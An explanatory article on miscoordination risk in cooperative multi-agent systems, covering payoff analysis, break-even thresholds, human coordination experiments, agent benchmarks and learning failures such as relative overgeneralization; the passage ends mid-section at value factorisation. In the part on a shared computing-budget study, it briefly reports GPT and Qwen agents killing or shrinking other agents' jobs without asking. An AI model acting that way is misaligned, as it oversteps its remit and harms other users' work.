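# Miscoordination risk in cooperative multi-agent systems: when a half-finished joint action is worse than doing nothing

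## What miscoordination risk is

Miscoordination risk is the danger that a team of agents with a shared goal starts a task that needs several of them at once, completes only part of it, and ends up worse off than if none of them had acted. An agent here is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools.

Take two robots at opposite ends of a heavy beam. If both lift, the beam moves to where the builders need it. If neither lifts, the beam stays on the ground, nothing breaks, and the robots get on with smaller jobs. If one lifts and the other does not, the beam tips and falls. With a number for each outcome, the situation looks like this:

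| | Robot B lifts | Robot B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A lifts** | 10 | −10 |
| **Robot A waits** | −10 | 2 |

Let S be the team's payoff from full success, D its payoff when it does not try, and F its payoff when it tries and fails. Here S = 10, D = 2 and F = −10. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the order S > D > F matters. The robots might as well always try if a failed lift left them no worse off than waiting, and they would have no reason to try if waiting had a higher payoff than a successful lift.

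A joint action is a combination of actions, one for each agent, whose result depends on the whole combination. Every cell of the table is a joint action, but "the joint action" usually means the combination worth attempting, here both robots lifting. Partial execution occurs when only some agents carry out their part, or when agents carry out parts of different plans, as when both robots lift but walk in opposite directions. The safe default is what the team does instead of attempting the joint action, which may be waiting, stopping, or working separately.

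Larger teams can split in many more ways. If ten robots each either lift or wait, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and in 1,022 of them some robots lift while others wait. Some of these will be worse than others, so F for a large team summarizes many outcomes.

Each cell of the table has one number because both robots always receive the same payoff. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) treats a problem as cooperative when the agents have a common reward like this. Neither robot can gain at the other's expense, so selfishness cannot cause any failure.

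### Why both lifting and both waiting are stable

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The beam example has two, one where both robots lift and one where both wait. If both are lifting and one switches to waiting, the team goes from 10 to −10. If both are waiting and one starts lifting, the team goes from 2 to −10. Both robots do better when both lift, but if both are waiting, neither can get the team there by switching alone.

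The stag hunt in game theory is a closely related problem. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and gives the better meal, but both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

Waiting in the beam task is less safe than choosing the hare in the stag hunt. A hunter who chooses the hare eats no matter what the other hunter does, but a robot that waits avoids a loss only if its partner also waits. If the partner lifts, the beam falls and both take the loss. Other tasks let an agent back out safely on its own. In a game that Claus and Boutilier study, two agents each have three actions. Two of these pay 10 if both agents choose the same one and bring a penalty if each chooses a different one. The third pays 2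 if both agents choose it and zero if only one does, so an agent can choose it without risking the penalty. For a designer, the first thing worth settling about a task is whether one agent can back out harmlessly on its own or only the whole team can.

### Miscoordination and conflict

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to choose or carry out matching actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the fullest published treatment of it as a risk. The report defines miscoordination as agents' inability to fit their actions together to reach a goal they clearly share, and measures its extent by how far they fall short of the best possible result.

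They also require the agents' goals to be identical, not merely alike. Two agents that each want a prize only one can have are rivals with symmetrical goals, while agents on a team that wins or loses the prize together have identical goals.

When agents' goals differ but still overlap, Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Suppose the two robots belonged to different firms, and each firm wanted to spare its own batteries. Each robot would then have a reason to let the other take more of the weight, and hard bargaining might lead them to drop the beam. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with identical goals that can talk to each other have a simple remedy. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie. The two firms' robots would need a different remedy because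 they do have a reason to lie.

In practice the border is not sharp. Even if two self-driving cars belong to different companies, a crash would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either, so Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as approximately the same.

Other writers define miscoordination differently. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in their survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as agents mixing actions from two equilibria that are each the best the team can achieve, as when one driver keeps left and another keeps right. The framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the word for breakdowns between cooperating agents, such as misread messages and bad handoffs. These definitions classify failures by how they happen, so a misread message that wastes a minute belongs to the same category as one that causes a beam to be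 dropped.

### Three complaints about teams

When people say a team of agents coordinates badly, they may mean that it does worse than its best possible result, worse than a single agent doing all the work, or worse than doing nothing. A team can fail one of these comparisons and pass another.

Under the mildest standard, which Hammond and colleagues use, agents miscoordinate whenever they fall short of the best possible result. Two robots that leave the beam on the ground score 2 where they could have scored 10, so they count as miscoordinating although nothing has gone wrong. Sometimes even a real mismatch between actions does no more harm than this. In *A Cordial Sync* (2020), two simulated agents have to move a piece of furniture together, and if their actions do not fit, both actions fail and nothing happens on that turn. The team loses some time and should try again.

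Most recent work on language-model agents compares teams with a single agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of coding agents, each adding one feature to the same software, with a single agent adding both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of the single agent. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss when the facts of a problem are split between two copies of a model that can talk to each other. It subtracts the pair's average score from the score of one copy that has all the facts. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models lost about half of their solo success, and stronger models lost less.

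These findings about teamwork do not show whether a team should have done nothing. A failed merge in *CooperBench* scores the same as an untouched repository, and scores in the experiments of Sun and colleagues run from 0 to 1, so neither scale has a score for an outcome worse than inaction. Comparing the team with a lone agent does not settle the question for the beam either, because one robot cannot lift it.

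Some of this work also mixes miscoordination with conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents to a single coordinator in 77 scenarios. When researchers' agents had to share a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30% of the best achievable value, while a single Opus 5 coordinator reached 64%. But the agents in a team served different users who wanted different things. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, which looks more like conflict than miscoordination.

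Miscoordination risk is the risk that a failed attempt at joint action leaves a team worse off than if it had done nothing, which can make the attempt a mistake from the outset. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example called Brittle Bridge. Two agents must cross a five-tile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. The team loses one point each turn and 1,000 points if the bridge collapses, so a pair that never agrees on who goes first does far better to wait on the bank than to set off together.

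*CoHuB* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, includes a physical counterpart of the beam example, in which two robots carry a table across an office and set it down beside a chair. The best of eight control methods succeeded in 39% of runs. With several of the others, the robots often lifted the table together but dropped it on the way. With another, they kept hold of it but moved inconsistently. Park and colleagues also tested individual stages of the tasks and found lower success wherever the robots had to interact, though they acknowledge that those stages may simply be harder. The success rate omits a distinction that matters to a buyer of such robots, because it scores a table that never left the floor (D in the beam example) the same as one that fell halfway across the room (F).

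### How a team comes to split

Agents with the same goal have no motive to let each other down. When they fail to act together, the cause is usually a lost message, different observations, incompatible conventions, or a fault in one agent. Some of the clearest examples come from military training exercises in 1995 and 1996. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists breakdowns among the simulated helicopter pilots in those exercises, which still relied on coordination plans their designers had written in advance.

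Agents can miscoordinate when a message is lost. The commander sent instructions while some pilots were busy with other tasks. Those pilots missed the instructions and could not select the right actions. In the beam example, robot A sends "lift on three" and robot B's radio drops the packet.

Agents can miscoordinate because they have **different observations**. One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle in the company's way but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. Every pilot acted sensibly on what it knew. Similarly, one robot's camera may show a clear path for the beam while the other's shows a person in it.

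Agents can miscoordinate because they follow incompatible conventions. A convention is a shared but arbitrary rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and it works only if everyone uses the same one. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Each rule works when all drivers follow it, but the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

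Newer models have the same problem without any special training. In a game that Hayler and colleagues used, one player sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and the other must guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −10. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. That player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a net 5 if the partner then names the animal in view. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" to mean cat, but GPT-5.2, the guesser, took it to mean dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5. Newer models have not reliably done better on this game, although Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as models became more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did.

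Miscoordination can result from a fault in one agent, even when the plan is sound and every agent understands it. In one case, a scout helicopter flew ahead of its company and crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely at the holding point for its report. The case also shows that waiting is not always the safe default, because the company had already left its base, and hovering partway through a mission is a form of partial execution.

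The causes need different remedies. If two robots attach different meanings to the same signal, a better radio won't help, but a shared code will. Neither will help if a motor seizes.

### Rash attempts and needless caution

A team facing this kind of task can be rash and attempt the joint action when it is likely to fail in part, or be too cautious and choose the safe default when the joint action would have succeeded.

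In the beam example, a failed attempt leaves the team with −10 instead of 2, a loss of 12. Holding back when an attempt would have succeeded leaves it with 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. These losses depend on the task. If the beam lay on soft ground and dropping it did no harm (F = 0), a failed attempt would lose only 2, while needless caution would still lose 8. The same three payoffs determine how likely success must be for an attempt to make sense.

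Needless caution is also harder to notice than a failed attempt. A fallen beam leads to an incident report, but when two capable robots never try to lift the beam, the day looks ordinary, with a score of 2, and nobody sees the loss unless someone works out what the robots could have done. People tend to notice needless caution only when it blocks something. In a video that Hayler and colleagues cite, two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to yield to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who tend to take the gap.

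Hayler and colleagues call the two errors over-coordination and under-coordination, and they regard under-coordination as the lesser evil. That is reasonable where a wrong guess is catastrophic, but less so where it does little harm. Their experiments show that correcting one error can cause the other. When they added an instruction to the agents' prompts to avoid arbitrary conventions, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. In a ten-round version, where partners have time to work out a code and profit from it, agents with the same instruction kept taking the safe option and never developed a code.

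## Deciding whether a joint action is worth attempting

Suppose a team that attempts a joint action completes it with probability q and otherwise executes it only in part. The expected payoff of an attempt, meaning the average over many tries, is qS + (1 − q)F. The safe default pays D. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

q = (D − F) / (S − F)

For the beam, this is 12/20, or 0.6, so the robots should lift if they expect to succeed more than six times in ten. An attempt averages 4 at q = 0.7, which is better than leaving the beam alone, and 0 at q = 0.5, which is worse.

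The break-even probability is the loss from a failed attempt divided by the combined loss from the two possible errors, here 12/20, or 0.6. On soft ground, where F is 0, it falls to 0.2. If dropping the beam causes a loss of 100, it rises to 0.927, and doubling the prize S to 20 then lowers it only to 0.85.

### Two agents that decide separately

A designer may not know q, but may know how reliable each robot is. Suppose each robot lifts with probability p, independently of the other. Both lift with probability p², exactly one lifts with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither lifts with probability (1 − p)². No harm follows if neither lifts, so the team's expected payoff is

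p²S + 2p(1 − p)F + (1 − p)²D

Subtracting D and dividing by p shows that the attempt pays when

p > 2(D − F) / (S + D − 2F)

For the beam this is 24/32, or 0.75. At that reliability both robots lift 56% of the time and one lifts alone 37.5% of the time, so the lift succeeds in 60% of the cases where at least one robot starts.

Robot A faces a narrower choice. It controls only its own action, and must decide what to do given that B lifts with probability p. If A lifts, the expected payoff is pS + (1 − p)F. If A waits, the expected payoff is pF + (1 − p)D, because the beam falls whenever B lifts alone. Lifting is the better choice when

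p > (D − F) / (S + D − 2F)

This is half the team's threshold, or 0.375.

When p is between 0.375 and 0.75, each robot is right to join, but the team would do better never to start. At p = 0.5, robot A expects 0 if it lifts and −4 if it waits, so it should lift. But two robots that each lift half the time average −2, while leaving the beam on the ground would give them 2. The results differ because A's partner may lift anyway, which makes waiting dangerous for A, whereas the team can choose for neither robot to lift.

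For a team in this gap, a designer can forbid the lift or make one robot always lift. If each robot lifts with probability 0.7, the average payoff is about 0.9, which is worse than waiting. If A always lifts and B still lifts with probability 0.7, the average is 4. When one robot is certain to lift, the attempt is better than waiting as long as the other lifts with probability above 0.6.

The 0.375 threshold applies only when a partner's lone attempt harms an agent that stays out. In the stag hunt, staying out is safe, so the threshold for joining is 0.6 again. An agent should therefore accept a lower probability that its partner will join when staying out would not protect it from the partner's failed attempt.

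| Threshold | F = −10 | F = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Team's chance of success, q | 0.6 | 0.927 |
| Reliability of each of two independent agents | 0.75 | 0.962 |
| Partner's reliability at which one agent should join | 0.375 | 0.481 |

As partial execution becomes more harmful (F gets worse), the two team thresholds approach 1, but the threshold for joining never exceeds one half, so the gap widens.

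### Larger teams

If ten robots must all lift, and each does so independently with probability p, they succeed with probability p¹⁰. The chance that all ten stay still is negligible at any useful reliability, so the lift is worth attempting only if p¹⁰ exceeds 0.6, which requires p to be above about 0.95. Ten robots that are each 90% reliable complete the lift only 35% of the time, and their average payoff is about −3.

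| Agents that must all act | Reliability each needs, F = −10 | Reliability each needs, F = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

Spare agents lower these figures, because the team can then succeed without everyone.

With ten robots, the threshold for joining barely changes. Assuming that every partial lift does the same damage, a robot should lift if each of its nine partners lifts with probability above about 0.49. If each partner lifts with probability 0.9, the robot's expected payoff is about −2 if it lifts and −10 if it waits, so all ten robots can make the best available choice and still drop the beam most of the time.

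### Risk dominance and the basin of attraction

Game theorists have a related test for games with two equilibria. One equilibrium risk-dominates the other if its action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action half the time, a definition that *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In symmetric two-player games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one with the larger Nash product, which is what one player would lose by being the only one to deviate, multiplied by what the other would lose by doing the same.

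*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies this test to a stag hunt for learning agents, where hunting together pays each agent 2 and foraging pays 1. A lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. The Nash product for hunting is 1 in every version, and for foraging it is 9, 49 or 121. Foraging therefore risk-dominates hunting in all three versions, by a wider margin as the penalty grows.

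The beam example gives the opposite result. Lifting has a product of 20 × 20 = 400 and waiting has a product of 12 × 12 = 144, so lifting risk-dominates. This holds for any F, because S is greater than D and both robots bear the penalty. A designer who relied on risk dominance would therefore favor the lift even with F at −100. Risk dominance tests whether one agent should act when its partner has a 50% chance of acting, not whether the team should attempt the joint action.

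A finer measure is the basin of attraction, which is the range of starting shares from which a behaviour takes over a population. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) describes a population whose members play the stag hunt and in which the more rewarding behaviour spreads. A stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth *a*, where *a* is less than 1. Stag hunting spreads to everyone if the share of stag hunters starts above *a*, and dies out if it starts below *a*.

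In a population of robots that meet in pairs to lift beams, lifting would spread whenever the share of robots that lift starts above 0.375, so its basin of attraction has size 0.625. With F = −100, the basin shrinks to 0.519. An agent is right to join if it thinks the probability that its partner won't join is below the basin size.

### What people do

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students play a "minimum-effort" game without talking. This account follows Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30,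 and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round, the students learned only the group's lowest effort.

Efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest level. They seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% reached the highest level by the fifth round. Free effort removes the penalty for trying alone, so F equals D and the break-even probability is zero. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

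Fixed pairs did much better under the same payoffs, with 90% of students reaching the highest effort within seven rounds. Team size explains part of the difference. In a simplified choice between efforts 7 and 1, a student should choose 7 if the chance that everyone else does so exceeds 50%. With fifteen independent partners, the student would have to be about 95.5% sure of each one to reach that threshold, compared with 50% sure of a single partner. But team size cannot be the whole explanation, because students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend in effort. A student with a fixed partner can accept a small loss in one round to encourage higher effort in the next.

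*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments, with 970 participants, and adds new experiments. In the main new one, 70 students played sixteen versions of the game side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Players earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare. The payoffs for mismatched choices varied from game to game.

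The size of stag's basin predicted behaviour fairly well. In the last round, 9% of students chose stag in the game where its basin was smallest (0.09), and 97% did where it was largest (0.77). Risk dominance was a rougher guide, since 40% chose stag in a game where it was risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.53, but 50% chose it in another where its basin was only 0.20. Students also chose stag more often when they played one game at a time than when they played all sixteen.

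In two of the sixteen games, students chose stag more often when choosing hare was also risky, as they should according to the formulas. A lone stag hunter earned 10 points in both games. In one, the partner who chose hare earned 65, and only 10% of students chose stag in the last round. In the other, that partner earned 25, and 57% chose stag.

That 57% is high enough to make hunting stag the right choice for one player, but too low for the pair to benefit. In this game a player should hunt stag if the partner does so with probability above 0.43, but the pair's average beats 60 points only if both do so with probability above 0.74. Random pairs from a population at 57% would average about 49 points each, worse than if nobody hunted stag. The 57% is an average, however, and sessions diverged with experience. One rose above 90% and another fell below 20%, as expected in a game with two basins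 of attraction.

In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) randomly paired 606 students for matches of three rounds. In each round, students first chose whether to pay 15 points to raise the value of the team task for the rest of the match, then chose between the team task and an individual task. Before any investment, the team task paid each student 87 points if both chose it, but a student who chose it alone received 17. The individual task always paid 73. The team task therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner would choose it with probability above 56/70, or 0.8.

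The students chose the team task 86% of the time and invested 65% of the time. Pairs made every choice efficiently in 43% of matches, and in 25% they failed to stay together on the team task throughout. Investment raised the reward and so lowered the 0.8 threshold as a match went on, which means the 86% is not a clean test of that threshold. Investment also seems to have worked as a signal, since a student was about ten percentage points more likely to choose the team task after the partner had invested in that round.

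*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) provides the sharpest test of how group size affects cooperation. Its players faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which they could gain by letting others down, so some failures to cooperate came from conflicting interests rather than miscoordination. Over the long run, however, the choice between starting to cooperate and never cooperating resembles a stag hunt. Among experienced players, 50% began by cooperating in pairs, but only 3.5% did in groups of four. In one version of the game, letting players chat freely beforehand raised the share who began by cooperating from under 1% to 95%.

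People can also solve the problem by choosing their partners. In minimum-effort experiments that the economist Arno Riedl describes, groups formed this way reached the highest effort whatever their size. High performers shut out low performers in the early rounds, and the low performers then raised their effort. Total welfare was 40% to 60% higher than in games where participants couldn't choose their partners.

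### Agents that succeed or fail together

The 0.75 threshold and the figures for larger teams assume that the agents act independently. Two robots may each lift 70% of the time and still produce very different results:

| How the robots' choices are related | Both lift | One lifts | Neither lifts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.9 |
| They tend to lift together | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4.4 |
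| They tend to lift when the other does not | 40% | 60% | 0% | −2.0 |

Robots that share a camera feed may tend to lift together and hold back together, while robots that each step in when the other hesitates may more often end up with only one lifting. In every case, the decision can be made by comparing how often the joint action fully succeeds with how often it is only partly executed. Each success gains S − D over the default and each partial execution loses D − F, so for the attempt to do at least as well as the default, successes must be at least 1.5 times as common as partial executions when F is −10, and 12.75 times as common when F is −100. Counting joint outcomes in trials is safer than multiplying the individual agents' reliabilities, because multiplying assumes that the agents act independently.

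Human data are mixed on whether partners choose independently. If each student in the experiment by Gill and colleagues had independently had an 86% chance of choosing the team task in each round, both would have chosen it in all three rounds in about 40% of matches. They did so in 75%. Successes clustered because partners could watch and respond to each other, and because some pairs faced better incentives than others.

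Boczoń and colleagues compared two predictions about group size. Larger groups should cooperate less if players expect the others to act independently, but size should not matter if players expect the others to act as one. The first prediction matched long-run cooperation better. When the experimenters moved from pairs to groups of four but cut the cost of cooperating enough to offset the extra uncertainty, long-run cooperation did not change significantly. Assuming that others act independently looks like a reasonable starting point for agents that have no shared history or signals, but a poor one for agents that do.

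### Penalties and defaults that vary

The formulas also assume that the designer knows F. If F varies but the designer knows its average, they can use the average in the rule for q. For example, a dropped beam might usually have a payoff of −10, but a payoff of −100 the one time in ten that it lands on something valuable. The average F is then −19, and the break-even probability rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

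When even the average is a guess, it helps to turn the formula around and ask how bad F could be before the attempt stopped being worthwhile:

F = (D − qS) / (1 − q)

A team that succeeds 90% of the time can tolerate an average F as low as −70, and one that succeeds 99% of the time can tolerate −790. The designer then only has to judge whether a half-finished lift could plausibly be worse than the team's limit, which is often easier than estimating F exactly.

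The value of doing nothing, D, may also change over time. Tambe's helicopters were already in the field when their scout crashed, and they could not hover indefinitely. If waiting gets worse while S and F stay the same, a lower chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. In the beam example, the break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the value of waiting falls from 0 to −5. A team that fixed its threshold at the start would then be too cautious.

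Waiting can also be better than acting now if the team can act later with better information. A pair with a 70% chance of success has an average payoff of 4 if it lifts now. If a short delay to exchange messages would raise that chance to 95%, the average payoff would rise to 9, so waiting is better as long as the delay itself reduces the payoff by less than 5. A team that compares lifting now only with never lifting would overlook this option.

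### When one failure is catastrophic

Expected value is a sensible guide when a team makes many attempts and can absorb its losses. It is harder to defend when a single failure could kill someone or end the project. With F = −100 and a 93% chance of success, an attempt averages 2.3, so lifting has a slightly higher expected value than the alternative. But over ten attempts, the team would be accepting a 52% chance of at least one failure for an average gain of 0.3 per attempt over the alternative.

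One reply is that the expected-value rule is sound, but F understates the loss. If a fall would also wreck the robots, F should include the loss of everything they could have earned afterwards. Suppose they would otherwise have earned 2 a day for 1,000 days. F is then about −2,010, and the break-even probability is 0.996. This makes the rule very cautious without any special treatment of catastrophes.

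This works for robots, which have a price. It works less well where people disagree about how to value the loss, or where nobody can estimate it. In those cases, a designer can set a limit on the probability of catastrophic partial execution and apply the break-even rule only to attempts that stay within it. Risk-averse training serves a similar purpose by giving bad outcomes extra weight. The human experiments offer little guidance on catastrophic losses. Dal Bó and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did not explain who chose stag, but their participants could earn at most $45.

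A limit can make the team too cautious. Suppose a designer allows at most one partial execution in 10,000 attempts, and the team's actual rate is one in 1,000. The limit rules out the attempt, so the team gets 2 instead of the 9.89 it would average if F really is −100. The limit is too strict unless the true loss is far greater than 100. The designer also has to show that the team meets the limit, which takes far more trials than showing that it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

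## Why learning agents give up on the joint action

A designer who knows the payoffs can use the break-even rule, but agents that learn by trial and error start without knowing them. They try actions and repeat those that brought high rewards, while their partners do the same. Early on, all the agents act more or less at random, so a joint action that needs every one of them is nearly always left incomplete. Each agent learns that doing its part leads to penalties and stops doing it, often for good, even though the joint action would succeed if they all tried it again later.

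### How an independent learner values its actions

Q-learning is a simple and widely used method of this kind. In its most basic form, an agent keeps a number Q for each of its actions, which is its estimate of what that action pays. After each attempt it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. If a robot values lifting at 4, lifts alone and receives −10, then with α = 0.1 its estimate drops to 2.6. Over many attempts, the estimate settles near the action's average reward.

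An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions and ignores everyone else's. If agents A and B must lift a beam together, A has an entry for "lift" but none for "lift while B lifts". A failed lift therefore lowers A's estimate of the value of lifting by the same amount whether B was trying something else or the beam was too heavy.

This does not matter in the beam example. A partner that picks at random between lifting and waiting lifts half the time. That is above the threshold for joining no matter how bad the fall is, so both robots learn to lift.

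But the robots learn to lift the beam only because they have just two actions. Suppose each can also sweep the floor, which gives the same reward as waiting. A random partner now lifts a third of the time, below the threshold of 0.375. Lifting averages −3.33 and not lifting averages −2, so the robots learn to leave the beam alone. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes a similar game, in which two agents each have three actions and get 3 if both take action A and −6 if only one does. A has a lower average reward than either alternative when the partner takes it with probability below 2/5, and a random partner takes it with probability 1/3. Most real agents have far more than three actions, so a random partner will rarely pick the matching one.

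### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier studied the effect in the three-action game described earlier, which has two actions that pay well when matched and one that is safe. Its full payoffs are:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Here k is the miscoordination penalty, the negative reward when one agent plays a and the other plays c. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, a and c each average (10 + 0 + k)/3, while b averages 2/3, so the safe action, b, looks better once k is below −8. With k = −100, a and c each average −30.

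After that, the agents' caution reinforces itself, because the more often one agent plays b, the more often its partner's best reply is b. Both settle on b, for a payoff of 2, and neither has any reason to try a or c again.

Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties between 0 and −100 and plotted how often the agents ended up with a payoff of 10. They did so less often as the penalty got worse, and at −100 Claus and Boutilier considered the safe outcome virtually certain. The decline is gradual rather than a sudden drop at −8, because a lucky run of early matches can make a or c look good in a particular trial.

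That curve is for joint-action learners, which see each other's actions and keep a separate value for every cell of the table. The paper reports the same general pattern for independent learners. Joint-action learners have more information but can still fail because of how they choose actions. One may have the correct value of 10 for both agents choosing a, but it weights each cell by how often its partner has chosen the partner's action in that cell. If the partner has mostly chosen b, the 10 adds little to the expected value of choosing a, so the agent doesn't attempt the joint action even though it has learned what it is worth.

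How quickly the agents stop exploring also strongly affects whether they give up on the joint action. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran independent learners on the penalty game with k = −100 in runs of 3,000 rounds. A temperature setting controlled exploration. An agent chooses almost at random when the temperature is high and nearly always takes the action that looks best when it is low. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a constant factor each round.

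| Temperature multiplied each round by | Trials ending on a payoff of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 within about 80 rounds, and the agents commit to the safe action before they have explored much. With a factor of 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the agents haven't finished exploring. Claus and Boutilier used factors of 0.9 and 0.99, which may partly explain why their agents did so badly. Independent learners can succeed despite a severe penalty, but their success depends on the decay factor, and Matignon and colleagues could find a suitable one only by trial and error, even in a game with nine cells.

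### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's other well-known example is harder:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, actions a, b and c yield agent 1 an average of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, and agent 2 an average of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore begin by choosing c and receive 5. While agent 2 plays c, agent 1 finds that b yields 6 and switches to it. Agent 2 then finds that b yields 7 and switches too.

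The agents get stuck there because if one now tries action a alone, the team gets −30. To reach 11, both must switch to a at the same time, but by this stage they explore so rarely that they almost never do. Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents followed this path. Even with the best exploration schedule Matignon and colleagues found, independent learners reached 11 in only 16% of 500 trials.

Claus and Boutilier also proved that, under standard conditions on learning and exploration, both kinds of learner almost surely end up at an equilibrium. The proof doesn't establish which one, and the joint actions with rewards of 7 and 11 are both equilibria. So when a team's learning curve goes flat, the agents have stopped changing but may not have found the best joint action.

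### Relative overgeneralization and shadowed equilibria

Both games show relative overgeneralization, a learning failure that *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse equilibrium do better against arbitrary choices by their partners. The safe action does tolerably with most partner actions, while the joint action does best only if the partner does its part. The agents are right that the safe action is better against a random partner, but they keep acting on that judgment when the partner could have learned to cooperate.

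This failure often results from payoffs that create what Matignon and colleagues call a shadowed equilibrium. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if one agent straying from the equilibrium can bring a lower payoff than the worst result of one agent straying from that joint action. In the climbing game, straying from (a, a) can bring −30, while straying from (c, c) brings 0 at worst, so (c, c) shadows the equilibrium with payoff 11. It also shadows the equilibrium with payoff 7, although (c, c) is not itself an equilibrium.

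A shadow does not always mislead the agents. In the penalty game with k = −5, the safe outcome shadows both of the good ones, but a and c still average 1.67 against a random partner, compared with 0.67 for b. Agents can also learn to avoid the joint action when there is no shadow. In the beam task with sweeping added, the robots learn not to lift, even though one robot straying brings −10 whether or not the others are lifting. To judge whether a task will trap independent learners, a designer should start with each action's average against a random partner.

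Agents can also learn to avoid situations that require coordination. Matignon and colleagues tested a game by Boutilier in which one agent first decides whether to enter a state where both agents must choose the same action. If they fail to match, they receive a penalty. Staying out earns a safe reward of 7. Without the penalty, independent learners reached the best outcome in all 200 trials. With a penalty of −100, they reached it in only 6%. In the other 94%, the first agent had learned to stay out, so no trained pair incurred the penalty.

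Agents that can watch each other have a better chance of learning the joint action. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds the climbing game into a simulated grid where two firefighters have to put out a fire together. The learners mostly found the better joint plans when the layout let them see each other during the moves that decided the outcome. However, these learners used update rules that give less weight to bad results than ordinary Q-learning does.

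### What value factorisation cannot represent

Independent learners don't take one another's actions into account, even during training, when they could. In a simulator, a designer can record every agent's actions and learn a value for each joint action, then have the agents act separately after training. This is difficult when there are many joint actions, and eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million.

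Value factorisation avoids that table. Each agent keeps values for its own actions only, and a rule combines one value per agent into an estimate for the team. The method in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), known as VDN, adds them up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

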